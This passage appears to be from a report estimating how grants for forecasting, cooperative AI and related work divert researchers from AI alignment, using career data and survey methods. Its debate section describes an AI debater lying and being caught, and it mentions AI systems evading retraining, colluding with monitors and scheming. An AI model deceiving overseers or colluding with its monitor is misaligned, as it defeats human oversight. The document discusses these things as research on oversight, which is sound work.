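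Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, wrote the longest reply. He said that FRI's research had informed AI companies' safety policies and interested senior US national security officials, but that he could not share most of the details. A public example is a tournament on existential risk that partly inspired Coefficient Giving's call for better AI benchmarks. Rosenberg conceded that experts and top forecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that he was uncertain whether forecasting research would have enough impact. Abramovitch answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it.

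Rosenberg wants funders to treat "AI measurement" as its own area, alongside technical AI safety research. If it had a reserved budget, individual forecasting grants would take little money from alignment, but the money could still go to either field when the funder sets the size of that budget.

A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge, who is also a highly rated forecaster, thought the post lumped together several kinds of work. He had investigated a grant to set up a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone he interviewed cared less about the forecasts than about the process of making them, which forced people to ask clear questions and bring disagreements into the open. The grant is unlikely to have drawn a researcher away from alignment, because the practice would mostly employ security analysts.

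Forecasting can also take much less time than it appears to. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helps run an annual survey in which hundreds of people predict AI progress. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post, he wrote that he had spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 survey and guessed that others had spent 20 to 60 hours in total. Excluding the participants' hours, that is one or two weeks of full-time work for one person.

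### Forecasting as a way to find talent

One reader defended forecasting grants by arguing that forecasting identifies able people who go on to do other important work. The examples were Lifland; Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the research organization Rethink Priorities and now works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy; and Joel Becker, a former top trader on Manifold who joined METR and worked on its studies of how much AI helps programmers.

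If the argument is right, a forecasting grant could eventually increase the supply of alignment researchers, and the loss to alignment would be smaller than the formula gives. However, the reader chose these examples because they had succeeded. Three successes would be impressive among 30 top forecasters but not among 3,000, and nobody in the discussion said how many people had done well at forecasting and then achieved nothing unusual. Abramovitch asked whether a good forecasting record had given these people opportunities they would not otherwise have had. They may have been talented people who also liked forecasting.

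A lawyer replied that forecasting had done that for him. He said he could never have worked with Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, if he had not been one of the best forecasters on Metaculus. At Epoch AI he co-wrote a report on how fast robot production could grow. Abramovitch objected that the lawyer's forecasting record had just led to more forecasting. The lawyer answered that most of the report was research and data collection. His record probably did help him, since Epoch AI would have had little other reason to notice a lawyer.

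Even so, none of these careers led to technical alignment. Lifland moved from forecasting tournaments to scenarios because he was more excited by work that requires deep thinking and introduces new ideas. Wildeford went into policy, as did the Swift Centre's representative, a former head of policy at ControlAI, which campaigns on AI risk. Becker's work at METR comes closest, but it measures how AI affects people's work and isn't aimed at changing what models do. A good forecasting record may be useful evidence of judgment for an employer in policy or grantmaking, but an alignment employer would still want to see research.

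A fairer test would compare the later careers of everyone who finished near the top of a tournament in, say, 2020 with those of similar people who never took part. If the forecasters were more likely to be doing alignment research five years later, a funder could subtract some of their expected output from the cost of a tournament grant. Until someone runs this test, it seems best to subtract nothing for tournaments and a little for projects that train forecasting models, since Chen made such a move.

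### The likely diversion share for each group

These ranges are judgments and rest on the same assumptions as those for cyberdefense.

| Group | Diversion share (p) |
|---|---|
| Judgment researchers | 0–0.03 |
| Platform builders | 0.01–0.06 |
| Forecasting modelers | 0.10–0.40 |
| Progress researchers | 0.05–0.25 |

Researchers who study judgment would need the most retraining, and they can instead return to universities or work for organizations that want better forecasts. The upper end of the range applies to those who already run experiments on how people evaluate AI. People who build forecasting platforms have more of the technical skills that alignment teams use, but alignment teams that need software engineers have many other candidates.

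The upper end of the range is slightly higher for forecasting modelers than for model developers in cyberdefense because so many of the early modelers also published on alignment. It isn't higher still because newer modelers come from a wider field and have lucrative alternatives. p could easily be below 0.10 for someone recruited from a forecasting start-up, and could be 0.5 or more for a student in a laboratory that already does alignment research.

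Progress researchers who build and run tests of AI agents belong near the top of their range. Those who survey experts or write scenarios belong near the bottom, because most known moves from that work have been into policy or strategy. A funder who counts testing for dangerous capabilities as alignment research should use a higher figure for the first group, since many of them could do that work with almost no retraining.

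## Whether cooperative AI researchers could do alignment research

Cooperative AI overlaps with alignment more than cyberdefense or forecasting does. Some people work in both fields, and some projects would fit either label. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a specialist funder, had published 17 grants by July 2025. Roughly ten paid for experiments, five for theory and two for work on institutions. Researchers doing these three kinds of work would have very different chances of getting an alignment job.

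### Experiments, theory and institutions

*Agent experimenters* put several AI agents in a shared situation and observe whether they cooperate. Some train agents by reinforcement learning in games, and others have language models bargain or manage a common resource. For example, the foundation gave Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine $450,000 to test how language models negotiate, deceive and reason about other agents. An alignment researcher who studies deception would run many of the same experiments. Agent experimenters mainly lack experience in working out how training shapes a single model's goals.

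*Game theorists* prove how rational agents will behave when the result for each depends on what the others do. Some specialize in mechanism design, which means finding rules that lead self-interested players to a desired outcome, such as the bidding rules for an auction. Game theorists' proofs are useful in alignment if an AI system behaves like a player with aims. Many game theorists would need to learn how real models are trained and where the models' behavior differs from the theory.

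*Institution researchers* study the laws, treaties and organizations that could govern interacting AI systems. For instance, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute 373,000 Swedish kronor to study how interactions between AI agents might threaten international peace. The foundation's 2026 summer school for 45 people also covered law and institutions, according to its *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026). Few institution researchers have the training for technical alignment work, and policy organizations are more likely to hire them.

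### Debate between two models

Game theorists and alignment researchers both study *debate*, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Debate works only if a false answer is harder to defend than a true one.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent, Alice, has written a social science paper that depends on a statistical assumption, and another AI, Bob, looks for mistakes in it. Alice begins by breaking her claim into smaller ones. She says the assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and she marks two-thirds of them as doing both.

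Suppose Alice is lying and at most half of the papers support her. Then at least one-sixth of all the papers are ones she has marked falsely. If Bob picks one of her marked papers at random, his chance of finding a false one is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

The judge then checks only that paper. If the paper is too hard to judge, Alice breaks the claim about it into smaller claims and the debate continues. Ten random picks would miss the lie only about 6 percent of the time.

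Alice could hide a lie better by claiming that 50 out of 99 papers support her. A single false one would then overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 when she marks two-thirds of the papers. If the debaters break claims down d times, Bob's chance of exposing a lie in one debate is at least

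1/ρ^d.

With 99 smaller claims at each of three levels, there are almost a million claims at the bottom. But if ρ is 4, Bob's chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would expose a lie 95 percent of the time.

Showing that the players have a reason to be honest requires game theory. In this protocol honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is a player's best choice whatever the opponent does. An earlier protocol offered a weaker guarantee, a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds a reply that beats it. Bob's reply can depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways, which makes the models harder to train. Cooperative AI researchers also study Stackelberg equilibria. In 2024 the foundation gave Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes $140,000 to study how agents can learn them. Theorists are still working on the basic game. *Rational Alignments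 of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) formally analyzes debate between superintelligent players, which the 2018 paper that introduced debate did not do.

However, a typical economist could not have written all of Li and colleagues' paper. The measure ρ comes from query complexity, a part of theoretical computer science that studies how many queries an algorithm needs. The paper also proves that no protocol for these problems can do substantially better if it uses people's verdicts but no knowledge of how they reach them. Further progress may therefore require experiments to find out how people judge.

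In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about science-fiction stories for three rounds. The debaters could quote from the story, which the judge could not read.

| Judge | No help | One model arguing for one answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

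More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate. When only one model argued, greater persuasiveness made them less accurate.

Hiding the story gave the debaters an obvious advantage over the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead used scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, and relied on the debating model being more capable than the judges. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 percent. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

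Researchers also have to find out what happens when they train models on the judge's verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate makes a weak judge's verdicts more accurate on tasks with checkable answers, a precondition for this training. According to Carro and colleagues, other recent experiments found that training through debate can reduce cheating, but debaters can also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

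Researchers who run experiments on AI agents already have most of the skills for experimental alignment research, since they design interactions between models, run them many times and analyze the results. A few people can do both the theory and the experiments. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares ways for a weak but trusted model to learn from powerful models it can't trust, and tests them on a code-checking task. Lewis Hammond is the Cooperative AI Foundation's research director.

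### What the Alignment Project asks of economists

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which the institute's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025) describes as a global fund of over £15 million for research on alignment and control. The institute's list of problems for economists, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, has four parts.

One part is information design, the study of what a player chooses to reveal. In a standard economic model, a sender selects evidence to influence a receiver. An AI system differs from this sender because its developers can retrain it after seeing what it does. A system that can predict this retraining may behave differently to avoid it, and the institute asks how that would affect a debate.

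Another part covers rules that still work when an AI system can do things its designers didn't foresee. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll proved that an employer who doesn't know all of a worker's options does best by paying a fixed share of output. His proof assumes that the worker can't do anything disastrous, such as sabotaging the company. The institute wants to know which arrangement would be best without that assumption.

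The institute also asks how AI systems with limited computing power will behave, and how systems that can read some of each other's code might make binding commitments or collude. One worry is that an AI agent could make a deal with the AI system meant to monitor it.

Cooperative AI researchers already work on several of these problems. The institute's suggested reading includes the Cooperative AI Foundation's report on the risks of interacting AI systems and a paper co-written by Nathaniel Sauerberg, who won one of the foundation's PhD fellowships. The same study of collusion could therefore count as alignment research if the institute paid for it and as systemic research if the foundation did.

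The foundation also pays for work that most people would call alignment. It gave Ariel Procaccia $233,264 to study how an AI system could follow the values of a whole group, and Mia Taylor £74,344 to study how models acquire unintended goals such as spite. These are two of its 17 published grants.

Some leading economists have begun to work on alignment. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, whose earlier work on information design and robust mechanisms the institute recommends, wrote *Mechanism design for alignment and control* (2026) with Andrew Koh. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with Australia's AI safety institute, cites that paper. These examples show that some theorists can move into alignment, but the recipients of the Alignment Project's first awards are a better guide to how many do.

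Work described as alignment doesn't always require the same skills as other alignment research. In *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, Bullard (2025) presents a branch of game theory as a way to align groups of AI agents. Most of her talk is about dividing agents with different skills into teams that can complete the most valuable tasks, and she treats safety as something to trade off against that value. A specialist in forming such teams would still have a lot to learn before doing research on deception by AI systems.

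A funder should decide what counts as alignment before estimating p. In the $1 million example with ten candidates waiting, alignment loses four researcher-years. Suppose two of the project's four researchers spend the year on debate and are as productive as the marginal hire. If the funder counts debate as alignment, the project produces two researcher-years of alignment research, so the net loss is two.

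The Alignment Project may also have raised p for game theorists. It deliberately chose areas that its organizers think the AI safety community underrates, so a theorist might otherwise have had trouble finding an alignment employer who wanted their skills. A professor with a grant doesn't need an employer's approval or a trusted referee at an alignment organization. Professors can also bring and supervise their own students, which is especially valuable when alignment is short of supervisors.

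### Where the foundation's early recipients went

The foundation's grant list can serve as a small sample of careers. Nine people appear on the seven grants that began between 2021 and 2023. The table shows what they did later, based mostly on the foundation's announcements.

| Recipient | Grant began | Later or related work |
|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer | 2021 | Mentored cooperative AI fellows in 2026 |
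| Jakob Foerster | 2021 | Supervisor of two cooperative AI fellows chosen in 2026 |
| Christian Schroeder de Witt | 2021 | Supervisor of two fellows chosen in 2025 |
| Sergey Levine | 2023 | Supervisor of one fellow chosen in 2025 |
| Akbir Khan | 2023 | Alignment research at Anthropic |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2023 | Had co-written a paper on alignment in 2018 |
| Joseph Halpern, Wolfram Barfuss, Natasha Jaques | 2023 | Present work unknown; grants ran until 2025 |

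One of the nine, Khan, moved to alignment. Four stayed in or close to cooperative AI, and the present work of the other four is unknown. The sample is too small to estimate how often researchers make this move. Unlike Khan, who was a doctoral student, most of the nine were established academics, who seldom change fields because of one grant.

Khan received £10,000 in 2023 to study *opponent shaping*, in which an agent considers how its actions affect what other agents learn and can use this to teach them to cooperate. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), which acknowledges the grant, extended the method to longer and more complicated games. His paper on debate came out two months later, in February 2024, and won a best paper award at ICML.

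By March 2025 Akbir Khan was at Anthropic. In *Multi-Agent Approaches to SuperAlignment* (2025), he presented opponent shaping, debate and methods for punishing AI systems that scheme as parts of one effort to align systems smarter than people. In his profile on the MATS website, he says he approaches the supervision of powerful AI mainly as a problem of several agents learning together. He has also been a grantmaker for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

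Khan's career is good evidence that an agent experimenter can do excellent alignment research, but not that the grant trained him for it, because he must have been working on debate at about the same time as opponent shaping. The grant also didn't keep him out of alignment. It was worth about 5 percent of an alignment researcher-year, and a British research council and University College London also funded his doctorate.

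### Whether cooperative AI takes or trains alignment researchers

In the first year of its PhD fellowship, the foundation chose 16 fellows from 177 applications (*Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*), though Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, gives the number of applications as 150. In the second year, it chose 14 from 240 (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*).

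Twelve of the 30 fellows had already been involved in alignment. Eight have biographies that mention MATS, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley or another alignment group. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley center's founder, advised two more, one described his research as technical alignment, and another had been a MATS scholar, although her biography doesn't mention it. One of the 12, Jennifer Za Nzambi, had trained language models to forecast and studied how to monitor models' reasoning before turning to coordination between agents. She could plausibly have taken a job in forecasting, alignment or cooperative AI.

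This supports the view that cooperative AI takes people from alignment, but 40 percent is probably too high an estimate of p. The foundation selected people who were clearly committed to cooperation problems, and some of the fellows' work at MATS was already about interacting agents. The fellowship also changes a person's career less than a job would. Most of the 2026 fellows receive money for conferences, computing and similar expenses, and only those who ranked in the top 1 percent of applicants get up to $40,000 a year toward living costs. Most would probably have stayed in their doctoral programs without it, so any loss to alignment would come from a change of thesis topic.

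Comparing the 12 fellows who had come from alignment with the one grant recipient who left for it is likely to understate how often researchers move from cooperative AI to alignment. The fellows' biographies were written at the start of their fellowships, so they don't cover later moves, and the first fellows have had less than two years to make one. One of them, Claude Formanek, has since managed research for a fellowship at AI Safety South Africa. That work could be useful to alignment, though he isn't doing alignment research himself.

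The foundation has also paid directly for training. Its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes a $34,147 sponsorship of two MATS scholars. Jinyeop Song measured how much power language-model agents gain in various tasks, and Zora Che studied how accurately models can assess their own knowledge. Woodside and Hendrycks would probably class both topics as alignment, the first under aversion to power and the second under honest AI. The sponsorship added two trainees to alignment only if it created extra places at MATS rather than filling existing ones. The foundation also supported a study of how norms of cooperation evolve among language models, which is further from alignment, through PIBBSS, a fellowship that compares natural and artificial intelligence.

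A new fellowship in Cape Town is a stronger example of training. Ten people from eight countries did research there from January to April 2026, according to the foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. About 1 in 100 applicants got in. The organizers estimated on Manifund that each fellow would cost $20,500, so ten would cost $205,000, less than one alignment researcher-year. Several mentors, including Conitzer and Max Kleiman-Weiner, were cooperative AI researchers who might not otherwise have supervised alignment projects. The fellowship could therefore add trained people to AI safety without taking much time from alignment's scarce supervisors. But some applicants came from places such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI and may not have needed the fellowship to enter the field.

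Evidence about later careers is less precise. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Clay's rough analysis of 647 people who had taken part in nine fellowships, including MATS and PIBBSS, found that about 80 percent were still working in AI safety. The figure doesn't separate alignment from policy or cooperative AI, and Clay leaves open how many would have entered the field anyway. Tilli reports that 74 percent of those at the foundation's 2024 summer school felt more motivated to pursue careers in cooperative AI. Any who do so are a loss to alignment if they would otherwise have worked on it, and possibly a gain if they would otherwise have taken ordinary software jobs. A funder would learn more from what happened to the fellowship applicants the foundation rejected than from either number.

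For now, a funder should treat people who already have alignment experience as possible losses to alignment research. It should count later alignment work as a benefit of the grant only for people who had no alignment experience beforehand, since those who did may already be counted in p.

The question became more important in June 2026, when the foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA (a British government research funder) announced up to $10 million for research on large groups of interacting AI agents. At $250,000 per researcher-year, that would pay for up to 40 researcher-years of alignment research. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* argues that making individual models safe is not enough, and offers projects up to $1 million over one or two years. The grants can pay for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, the people most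 likely to be choosing between fields.

Much of the $10 million may never have been available to alignment organizations. Some of it might have been, because Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) links the call to a Schmidt Sciences program on trustworthy AI that covers the risks of frontier systems. One of the call's four priorities, oversight and control of groups of agents, is close to alignment. The others are test environments, the behavior of agent networks, and systems for identity, reputation and commitment. A project on oversight would probably attract people with a higher p than one on reputation systems, and more of its results might count as alignment research.

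### Estimates for the three groups

These ranges depend on the same assumptions as the earlier ones and exclude people whose work on the project the funder already counts as alignment.

| Group | Diversion share (p) |
|---|---|
| Agent experimenters | 0.15–0.45 |
| Game theorists | 0.03–0.20 |
| Institution researchers | 0–0.03 |

The range for agent experimenters is slightly higher than the range for people who train forecasting models, because many of the foundation's fellows already had links to alignment and because agent experimenters have fewer obvious alternatives at trading firms and prediction markets. Someone who has just finished a MATS project belongs near the top of the range, while someone from a university lab that trains agents to play games or drive cars belongs near the bottom.

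Most game theorists can continue their academic work if they don't get a grant, so their range is lower. The upper end applies to those who already study debate, collusion or commitment and could apply to a funder such as the Alignment Project. Researchers who study institutions would usually go into policy or stay at a university.

A team of three agent experimenters and one game theorist would take about 0.5 to 1.6 people away from alignment on average, several times as many as the cyberdefense team of three security engineers and one model developer. If the theorist is a professor who would have brought several students into alignment, the loss could be much larger than one would estimate from the theorist's low p.

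## Finding out what applicants would do without the grant

The diversion shares given so far for cyberdefense, forecasting and cooperative AI are judgments based mostly on career histories. A funder with many applications can improve on them by asking applicants for their next-best option, comparing people who narrowly won funding with people who narrowly missed it, or tracking what everyone does after a program closes.

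### Asking applicants for their next-best option

MATS asked the 63 participants in its winter 2023–24 program to complete the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…" (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*). The most common answer, at 24 percent, was independent alignment research without a mentor. Another 21 percent said they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, 13 percent would have done alignment research with a mentor, and 13 percent would have taken classes. At most 37 percent, then, said they would have done alignment research anyway. The share may be lower because some may have chosen both kinds of alignment research. According to the summary, participants could give several answers, although they were told to pick one.

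These people had just joined an alignment program, so the 37 percent figure is not an estimate of p for a systemic project. But a systemic funder could ask almost the same question: "If nobody funded this project, what would you most likely be doing next March?" It should also ask what the applicant would do if only this funder refused, since the applicant may have another donor in mind. One MATS participant named a research job at an AI company but added that it might not have been realistic. Another named a rival fellowship, or doctoral research if that fellowship didn't exist either. So it is worth asking applicants for a second choice, and for any offers they received or applications they sent in the past six months.

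Supervisors need a separate question about what they would do without the grant. Among the MATS mentors who answered, 74 percent said that mentoring took time from projects they were pursuing outside the program. A professor who spends one day a week on a systemic project may be giving up a day of alignment supervision, and a funder would not learn this from the junior staff's answers.

Applicants will guess which answer helps them get the grant. They will deny any interest in alignment research if they think the funder worries about drawing people away from it, but may claim to be about to join an alignment team if they think the funder likes committed AI safety people. Since the bias can go either way, the funder can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. Instead, it could tell applicants that an outsider will collect their answers and keep them sealed until the funder has made its decisions.

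*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) is a good model for the wording. Myers and Tham offered hypothetical grants to 4,175 American professors, randomly varying the size from $100,000 to $2 million and the length from two to ten years. Each professor chose the two most important changes the grant would make possible from a list of five, such as taking more risks, working faster or being more accurate. Only 17 percent chose accuracy, though few researchers would say they didn't want to be more accurate. The professors also saw a short grant of a stated amount and named the amount that would make a longer one equally attractive. On average, they would give up roughly $50,000 for an extra year.

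A systemic funder could ask applicants whether they would choose the grant or a hypothetical alignment job, varying the job's salary at random. If 10 percent chose the job at $120,000 and 25 percent at $200,000, the funder could estimate how many would take it at the salary alignment organizations actually pay. This measures only applicants' willingness to take the job. The funder could check whether employers would offer them one by showing employers their CVs.

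The researchers tested whether the professors were answering truthfully by comparing their stated salaries with public records where these existed. The correlation was about 0.75, which is reassuring, but the professors had nothing to gain by lying. A funder can run a stricter test by checking a year later what rejected applicants did. If only half of those who said they would go into alignment did so, the funder could halve the next round's figure.

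Myers and Tham also found that making a grant 15 to 30 percent larger or longer changed the chance that a researcher would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. They conclude that a grant's design matters more for who applies than for what the winners do. A p measured on one-year grants of $100,000 may be wrong for three-year grants of $1 million, because different people will apply.

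### Comparing applicants on either side of the funding line

People who narrowly miss a grant are usually much like people who narrowly win one, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) applied this comparison to applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. Reviewers scored each application, and the NIH mostly funded them in order of score until the money ran out.

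The line did not fully determine who got funded, because the NIH made exceptions and some rejected scientists won a grant later. Jacob and Lefgren therefore compared scientists whose scores fell on either side of the line, and divided the difference in publications by how much the line changed the chance of funding. A grant worth about $1.7 million produced only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. Their explanation is that scientists who were denied an NIH grant often found other money and continued their research.

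To estimate p, a funder would check whether each applicant is doing alignment research a year later, which is a simpler outcome than publications. It would need every applicant's score and role, a funding cutoff that it does not move to let in favorites, and permission to contact applicants again. It would also have to ask who is paying for their current work.

Harvard's People Lab has studied a similar question in public service. *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* uses data from professional profiles to compare fellows with unsuccessful finalists among more than 2,000 applicants to four American programs. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job. The other finalists more often went to universities, consulting or law firms, and private companies. A funder of systemic research would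 want a similar list of where unsuccessful applicants went, with alignment as one of the destinations.

AI safety has nothing comparable. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programs, found that none had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. There are plenty of rejected applicants to follow. MATS accepted 15 percent of 429 applicants that winter, and Rocket and colleagues call those who just missed a place "generally quite talented". One mentor, Neel Nanda, trained 30 people for a month and kept 10. The other 20 would make an interesting comparison group, although he chose the 10 partly on performance, so the groups were not equally good.

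Rejected applicants have little reason to answer a funder's questions. Only 3.3 percent of the professors whom Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey. But they had randomly varied the incentives and reminders, and completion rose from about 1.9 percent with neither to 4.5 percent with the largest incentive and the most reminders. This let them estimate how professors who responded only when given more incentives or reminders differed from other respondents, and correct for those who never replied. A funder could do the same by randomly varying who gets a small payment and two reminders.

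Funding from other sources is a more serious problem. *Select examples of adverse selection*, by a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, describes proposals that a central funder rejected, many of which other grantmakers or private donors later funded. The examples are anonymous and hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens. But if most rejected systemic safety researchers get funding elsewhere, few will move to alignment research, and the funder that rejected them may wrongly conclude that they couldn't or wouldn't make the switch.

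The comparison also applies only to people near the line. The best applicants may already have alignment offers, in which case their p is higher. A round with six applicants on each side of the line is too small to learn much from, so a funder would probably have to pool records from several years or share them with other funders.

### Tracing careers after a program closes

When a whole program ends, strong and weak researchers lose their funding together. Tracking their next jobs can therefore show something about what the best researchers do without a grant, which a comparison of applicants near the funding line misses. The closure of Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund is an obvious opportunity to do this.

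The funder should first list everyone its grants employed on the day the closure was announced, including junior staff not named on any proposal. It should then record each person's work and source of pay after six months, a year and two years. A list drawn up later would miss people who left early because they expected the closure.

Finding these applicants later is hard. FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* describes a study of US government technology fellowships, which found that a "surprising number" of former fellows were not publicly traceable within a year. In AI safety, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* covers only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of the total. Someone who joins a famous alignment team has much more reason to update a profile than a security engineer who returns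 to a bank or starts classified work, so counting only the people one can find will tend to make p too high.

Official records would help. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* recommends linking UMETRICS, a database of university research grants, to state records of unemployment and earnings. The linked records would cover people who have no public profile, but they would show only employer and pay, so they couldn't be used to tell whether someone at an AI company works on alignment or on something else, such as advertising.

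A closure also differs from a single refusal. Fifty forecasters looking for work at once will compete for the same few alignment posts, so a smaller share of them will get in than if only one project had closed. But if the funder moves its forecasting budget to alignment, it will create posts that a single refusal would not.

### The MATS placement rate

MATS wrote in a recruitment post that 80 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In a later post, MATS gave about the same figure for its alumni, out of 446 fellows to date. Both figures include security work, so they cover more than alignment.

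MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and got replies from 72, or 46 percent of those in its first four programs. Of those who replied, 49 percent were working or interning on alignment or control and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, 78 percent in all. The share among all alumni of those programs could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the people who didn't reply were doing such work, to 90 percent, if all of them were.

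Even an exact figure of 80 percent would not show what MATS changed. Suppose 80 of 100 alumni work in AI safety. If 70 would have done so anyway, the program added 10 people, and if only 20 would have, it added 60. It is quite plausible that many alumni would have entered the field anyway, because MATS told applicants that it was looking for people who already wanted a career in AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a fellowship that admits less committed people may keep fewer of them in the field but has more room to change what they do. A program with a 50 percent placement rate could therefore add more researchers than one with an 80 percent rate.

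The 2024 survey offers some evidence that MATS has a real effect. 78 percent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, though the evidence would be stronger if the figure separated the two answers. Ten percent of the alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months, so part of the effect is that work was published sooner. The winter survey suggests that most participants would have spent that winter on something other than alignment without MATS, but a student who would have taken classes might have started alignment research the following summer.

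Funders of systemic research can make the same mistake in reverse. If 90 percent of the people on a cyberdefense grant are still in cyberdefense two years later, that doesn't show that p was at most 0.1, because the grant may be the reason they stayed.

### An example with 40 rejected applicants

Suppose a funder turns down 40 applicants for systemic grants and finds all of them a year later. Eight are doing alignment research, 20 are doing the systemic work they proposed, funded by someone else, and 12 have left both fields. The naive diversion share is 8/40, or 20 percent.

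Twenty percent is a fair estimate of what happens when only this funder says no, provided that the next applicants and the other donors are similar. With only 40 people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 35 percent. The funder should also look at who the eight were. If seven came from 20 model developers and one from 20 program analysts, the shares would be 35 and 5 percent, and 20 percent would be far too high for a project that employs only analysts.

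The funder may not infer that 20 percent would enter alignment if nobody paid for systemic work. The 20 people who found other money never had to choose. If none of them would have gone into alignment, the share is still 20 percent, and if all of them would have, it is 28/40, or 70 percent. Among the 20 whose systemic work really stopped, eight went into alignment, which is 40 percent. Jacob and Lefgren's scaling gives the same number: refusal put 20 percent of applicants into alignment and stopped the systemic work of 50 percent, and

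0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

But this holds only for people whose work depends on the one funder. Those who found another donor may be more committed to systemic research, or they may be better researchers, in which case alignment employers would want them more.

In the $1 million example with one waiting candidate, alignment loses 1.64 if p is 0.2, 2.28 if p is 0.4 and 3.24 if p is 0.7. A small funder can use the first figure, but a funder that supplies most of a field's money and is thinking of leaving has to consider all three. The small funder should still ask where the other money came from, because a donor who funded the 20 with money meant for alignment has taken on the cost that the refusal was meant to avoid.

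The rejected applicants' choices are a weaker guide to what the accepted applicants would have done without the grant. The funder could check both groups again a year after the grants end. If four of 40 funded researchers have entered alignment by then, and the rejected group still has eight of 40, the lasting difference is only 10 percentage points.

Asking the 12 who left whether they applied for alignment jobs would also be useful. If six did and nobody had time to supervise them, the share could rise from 20 to 35 percent once employers have more senior staff.

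## How much output is lost when a researcher changes field

A rejected applicant who goes into alignment may produce less there than in the field they left. The formula accounts for this with the relative output, q, which is assumed to be 0.8 in the $1 million example. If one candidate is waiting and all four people on the project would move, alignment loses 3.4 when q is 0.8 and 1.9 when q is 0.3.

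Nobody has measured q for systemic researchers, but several studies in other sciences look at what happens when people change direction. They compare researchers with their own earlier work or with colleagues who stayed put, whereas q compares them with the marginal alignment hire. A funder can connect the two by writing

q = a × k.

*a* is the researcher's productivity in their own field relative to that of the marginal hire in alignment, and *k* is the fraction of that output the researcher keeps after moving. For example, a forecaster who is 50 percent more productive than the marginal hire (*a* = 1.5) and keeps 60 percent of her output (*k* = 0.6) has a *q* of 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The studies help estimate only *k*. To estimate *a*, a funder has to ask people who know the researcher's work.

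### The pivot penalty

In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far researchers move from their earlier work, using 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1980 to 2015. For each paper, they counted how often its reference list cites each journal. They compared these counts with the counts for everything the same author had published in the previous three years. The size of the pivot is

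1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u and v are the two lists of counts. It is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if the two lists have no journals in common. Suppose a researcher has only ever cited one machine-learning journal. If she writes a paper with half its references to that journal and half to a security journal, her pivot is 0.29. If three-quarters of the references are to the security journal, it is 0.68.

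Three researchers who published on COVID-19 illustrate the scale. One had already worked on a related coronavirus and scored 0.18. Another had studied HIV and influenza vaccines and scored 0.51. The third had modeled crime and scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the spread of COVID-19.

Papers with the smallest pivots, meaning those closest to their author's earlier work, received about 30 percent more citations than the average for their field and year. Papers with the largest pivots received about 55 percent fewer than average, or about a third as many as those with the smallest. Hill and colleagues also looked at hits, the 5 percent of papers with the most citations in their field and year. When researchers entered a new field, out of 22 broad ones, their average pivot rose from about 0.5 to 0.7, which is associated with a 40 percent lower chance of a hit.

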